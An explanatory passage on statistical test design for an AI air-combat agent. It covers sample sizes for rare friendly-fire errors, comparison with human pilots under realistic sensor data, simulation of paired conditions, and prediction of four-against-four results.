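Testing for rare errors requires more data. To be 95 percent confident that the agent fires at a friendly aircraft in fewer than 1 percent of encounters, testers would need about 300 encounters without such an error. Most of these would have to take place in simulation, with enough real flights to check that the simulated sensors' errors are realistic.

Human pilots should fly the same tests, because poor sensors make the fight harder for them too. Suppose that with perfect data the agent beats a standard opponent 80 percent of the time and human pilots beat the same opponent 60 percent of the time, but with real sensors the agent wins 45 percent and the pilots win 55 percent. A test with perfect data would lead the Air Force to pick the agent, even though the pilots would be the better choice for the mission.

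Changing one condition at a time can also miss dangerous combinations. An agent may cope with either gaps in its sensor data or several other aircraft, but when it faces both, it may mistake a friendly aircraft for the enemy if the two cross during a gap. Testing all 21 pairs of the seven conditions would take almost 2,000 more fights at 93 each. Testers could run every pair in simulation and fly only those that reduce the agent's performance most. Computing power is unlikely to prevent this. AIN reports that a new center in Sweden lets Saab repeat a one-hour flight test a billion times in the time its older processors took to repeat it 1,200 times.

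The last step is the full four-against-four fight, with every condition changed. Before flying it, testers should use the earlier results to predict the win rate of the agent's team, and record the prediction. If they predict 45 percent and the team wins close to that, they have some reason to extend dogfight results in this way for similar agents. If the team wins only 15 percent, they should treat the group fight as a separate task and judge agents by how they perform in it, whatever their record in dogfights.
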